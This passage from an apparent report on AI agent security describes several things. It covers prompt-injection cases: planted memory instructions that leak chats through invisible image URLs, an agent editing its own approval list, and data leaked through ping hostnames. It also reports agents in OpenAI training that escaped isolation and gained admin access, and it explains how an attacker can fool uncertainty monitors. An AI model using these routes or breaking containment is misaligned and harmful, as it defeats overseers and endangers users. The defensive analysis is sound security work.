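In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, a malicious document or website planted instructions among the user's saved preferences. The Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by placing them in the web address of an invisible image. Amp, a programming agent, could edit its own settings file, so an injection could make the agent add commands to the list of those that ran without approval. Making that file read-only for the agent would have prevented this even if the injection fooled the model.

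A small gap can defeat a sensible policy. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted ping, which tests network connections. Ping looks up the name of the computer it contacts, so an attacker could leak secret data by having the agent put it into that name. In the Cursor attack, the developer had switched off the approval step.

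The classification is less exact than the table suggests. The paper's descriptions of the attacks add a violation of least privilege to the ChatGPT case and two further violations to the Cursor case. All eleven attacks fall under "information flow" partly because the category is so broad, covering both data leaking out and instructions coming in. Ten of the eleven came from reports by one security researcher, J. Rehberger, and may not be typical. Nobody rebuilt the products with the proposed protections and repeated the attacks. Even so, several of the faults had specific repairs, such as blocking a command or protecting a file, while the model's tendency to follow planted text has no known repair of that kind.

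### When the model finds the gaps

A capable model may itself search for weaknesses in the system that confines it. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents broke out of their restrictions while pursuing their assigned tasks, with no outside attacker directing them. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated and to reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

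*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete enforcement. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could make outside requests for them, and several runs could exchange messages by writing to its shared storage. On this view, engineers can close both routes, so the incident doesn't prove that containment is impossible.

That explanation is plausible, but it came after the agents had found the routes. The enforcement therefore needs the same adaptive testing as the model, with capable agents among the testers. A small monitor built for one purpose gives an agent less to exploit than a large shared service. Engineers can usually repair a known gap like any other software fault, but they can't be sure they have found all the gaps.

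### Falling back when the model is unsure

Many models only make predictions and have no tools to restrict. A system can still limit the damage from their mistakes by measuring how uncertain each prediction is and switching to a safer option when the uncertainty is too high. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic et al., MLSys 2026) tested this on three tasks in running computer systems.

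| Task | Warning signal | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how heavily a planned server will use its memory | Spread of a Bayesian network's predictions | A slow simulation or a designer's judgement | On an unfamiliar server, the error rose from 8.7 to 47.7 percent and the spread from 1.2 to 15.6 |
| Assign processors to a social network's servers | Width of the conformal prediction range | A simple rule based on processor use | 2 to 11 percent fewer violations of the service's performance targets |
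| Choose which of two drives handles a request | Distance from the average training input | Send the request to both drives and use the first reply | The 99.9th-percentile delay fell by 56 percent |

In the server example, six ordinary models had errors of 6.6 to 8.5 percent on familiar types of server and 56 to 94 percent on a new type. The Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, also did badly on the new type, but its predictions varied much more there, which is a useful warning. When Gohil and colleagues trained it on only two server types, it gave fairly accurate predictions, with little variation, for two new types that resembled them. A designer could therefore use the quick prediction for similar servers and run the simulation for the others.

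The time available determines which fallback is practical. A designer can wait hours for a simulation. The processor system makes a decision every second, so it runs the simple rule alongside the model and always has a second answer ready. The drive system has only microseconds. Measuring a distance took about 7 microseconds, while a Bayesian network took 238, longer than a typical request to the drive. With the distance measure, the system sent about 5 percent of requests to both drives.

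For machines that can injure people, the fallback can be a verified controller, a simpler program that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop, plus 10 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. A controller that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is within 50 metres will stop in time, whatever the driving model does. This takeover depends on distance and speed, so an attacker can't prevent it by making the model confident. But if the distance comes from the same camera and vision model, one attack can deceive both the driving model and the controller.

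### Fooling the warning signal

Gohil and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs but no attackers. An attacker wants an input that makes the model wrong without raising the alarm, and can search for both at once by trying to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) − λ·*U*(*x* + δ).

*L* is the model's loss, *U* is the measured uncertainty, and λ says how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm.

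An attacker may not need this extra effort to get past a distance alarm. In the linear picture filter used earlier, the attacker moved each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 and lowered the total by 2. The whole change has length √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If pixel values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a typical picture lies about 28.9 from the average picture. The attack typically moves it to about √(28.9² + 1²), an increase of less than 0.02. Ordinary pictures' distances from the average vary by more than that, so the alarm would rarely detect the attack.

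Other estimators, such as ensembles, would be harder to fool, but an attacker can include them in the search too.

An attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose. If the photo site falls back on a simple rule whenever its filter is uncertain, an attacker who knows a way past the rule will upload pictures that make the filter uncertain. The fallback should therefore be safe to use on every input. If the fallback is a moderator, the site needs the same limits on pictures that make the filter uncertain as on pictures about which several filters disagree.

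### Why the model still needs work

Some harms, including the false summary, remain despite outside controls, and only a better model can reduce them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The paper adapts CaMeL so that the planning model writes every branch of the task in advance. An attacker can't add a branch, but can display a fake cookie notice that leads the agent to click through to a malicious site. A policy offers little help because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is on the screen. The paper adds two checks, one comparing the screen with the page's code and the other using a second vision model, and shows how attackers could get round each. A vision model that was harder to fool would help prevent these attacks.

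A more robust model also leaves fewer harmful requests for the enforcement to block. Suppose the model obeys one injection in 50, and the enforcement misses one harmful request in 100. If these failures are unrelated, one injection in 5,000 succeeds. An attacker who already knows a gap in the enforcement only has to fool the model, so one injection in 50 succeeds, whereas all of them would if the model always obeyed.

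Better planning also makes strict designs more practical, as the results for CaMeL and FIDES show. But more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. In the two model families that Xu and colleagues compared by size, larger undefended models followed injected instructions more often.

### Checking a design

An operator can judge a proposed system by asking:

1. If the model did exactly what an attacker wanted, what is the worst it could do with its present permissions?
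2. Which of those permissions could the operator remove without stopping the task?
3. Does the monitor check every route out, including links, images, network lookups and shared services?
4. Can the model change its own policy, settings or long-term memory?
5. Who writes the policy, and can untrusted text influence it?
6. Do labels stay attached when a model summarises data or passes them to another agent?
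7. How many approvals will each person have to give in a day, and does trusted code supply the facts on the screen?
8. What happens if the monitor fails, the model is uncertain or no moderator is free?
9. Which harmful results would still comply with every rule, and who would notice them?
10. How many ordinary tasks does the protected system complete with the operator's own model, and how long do they take?
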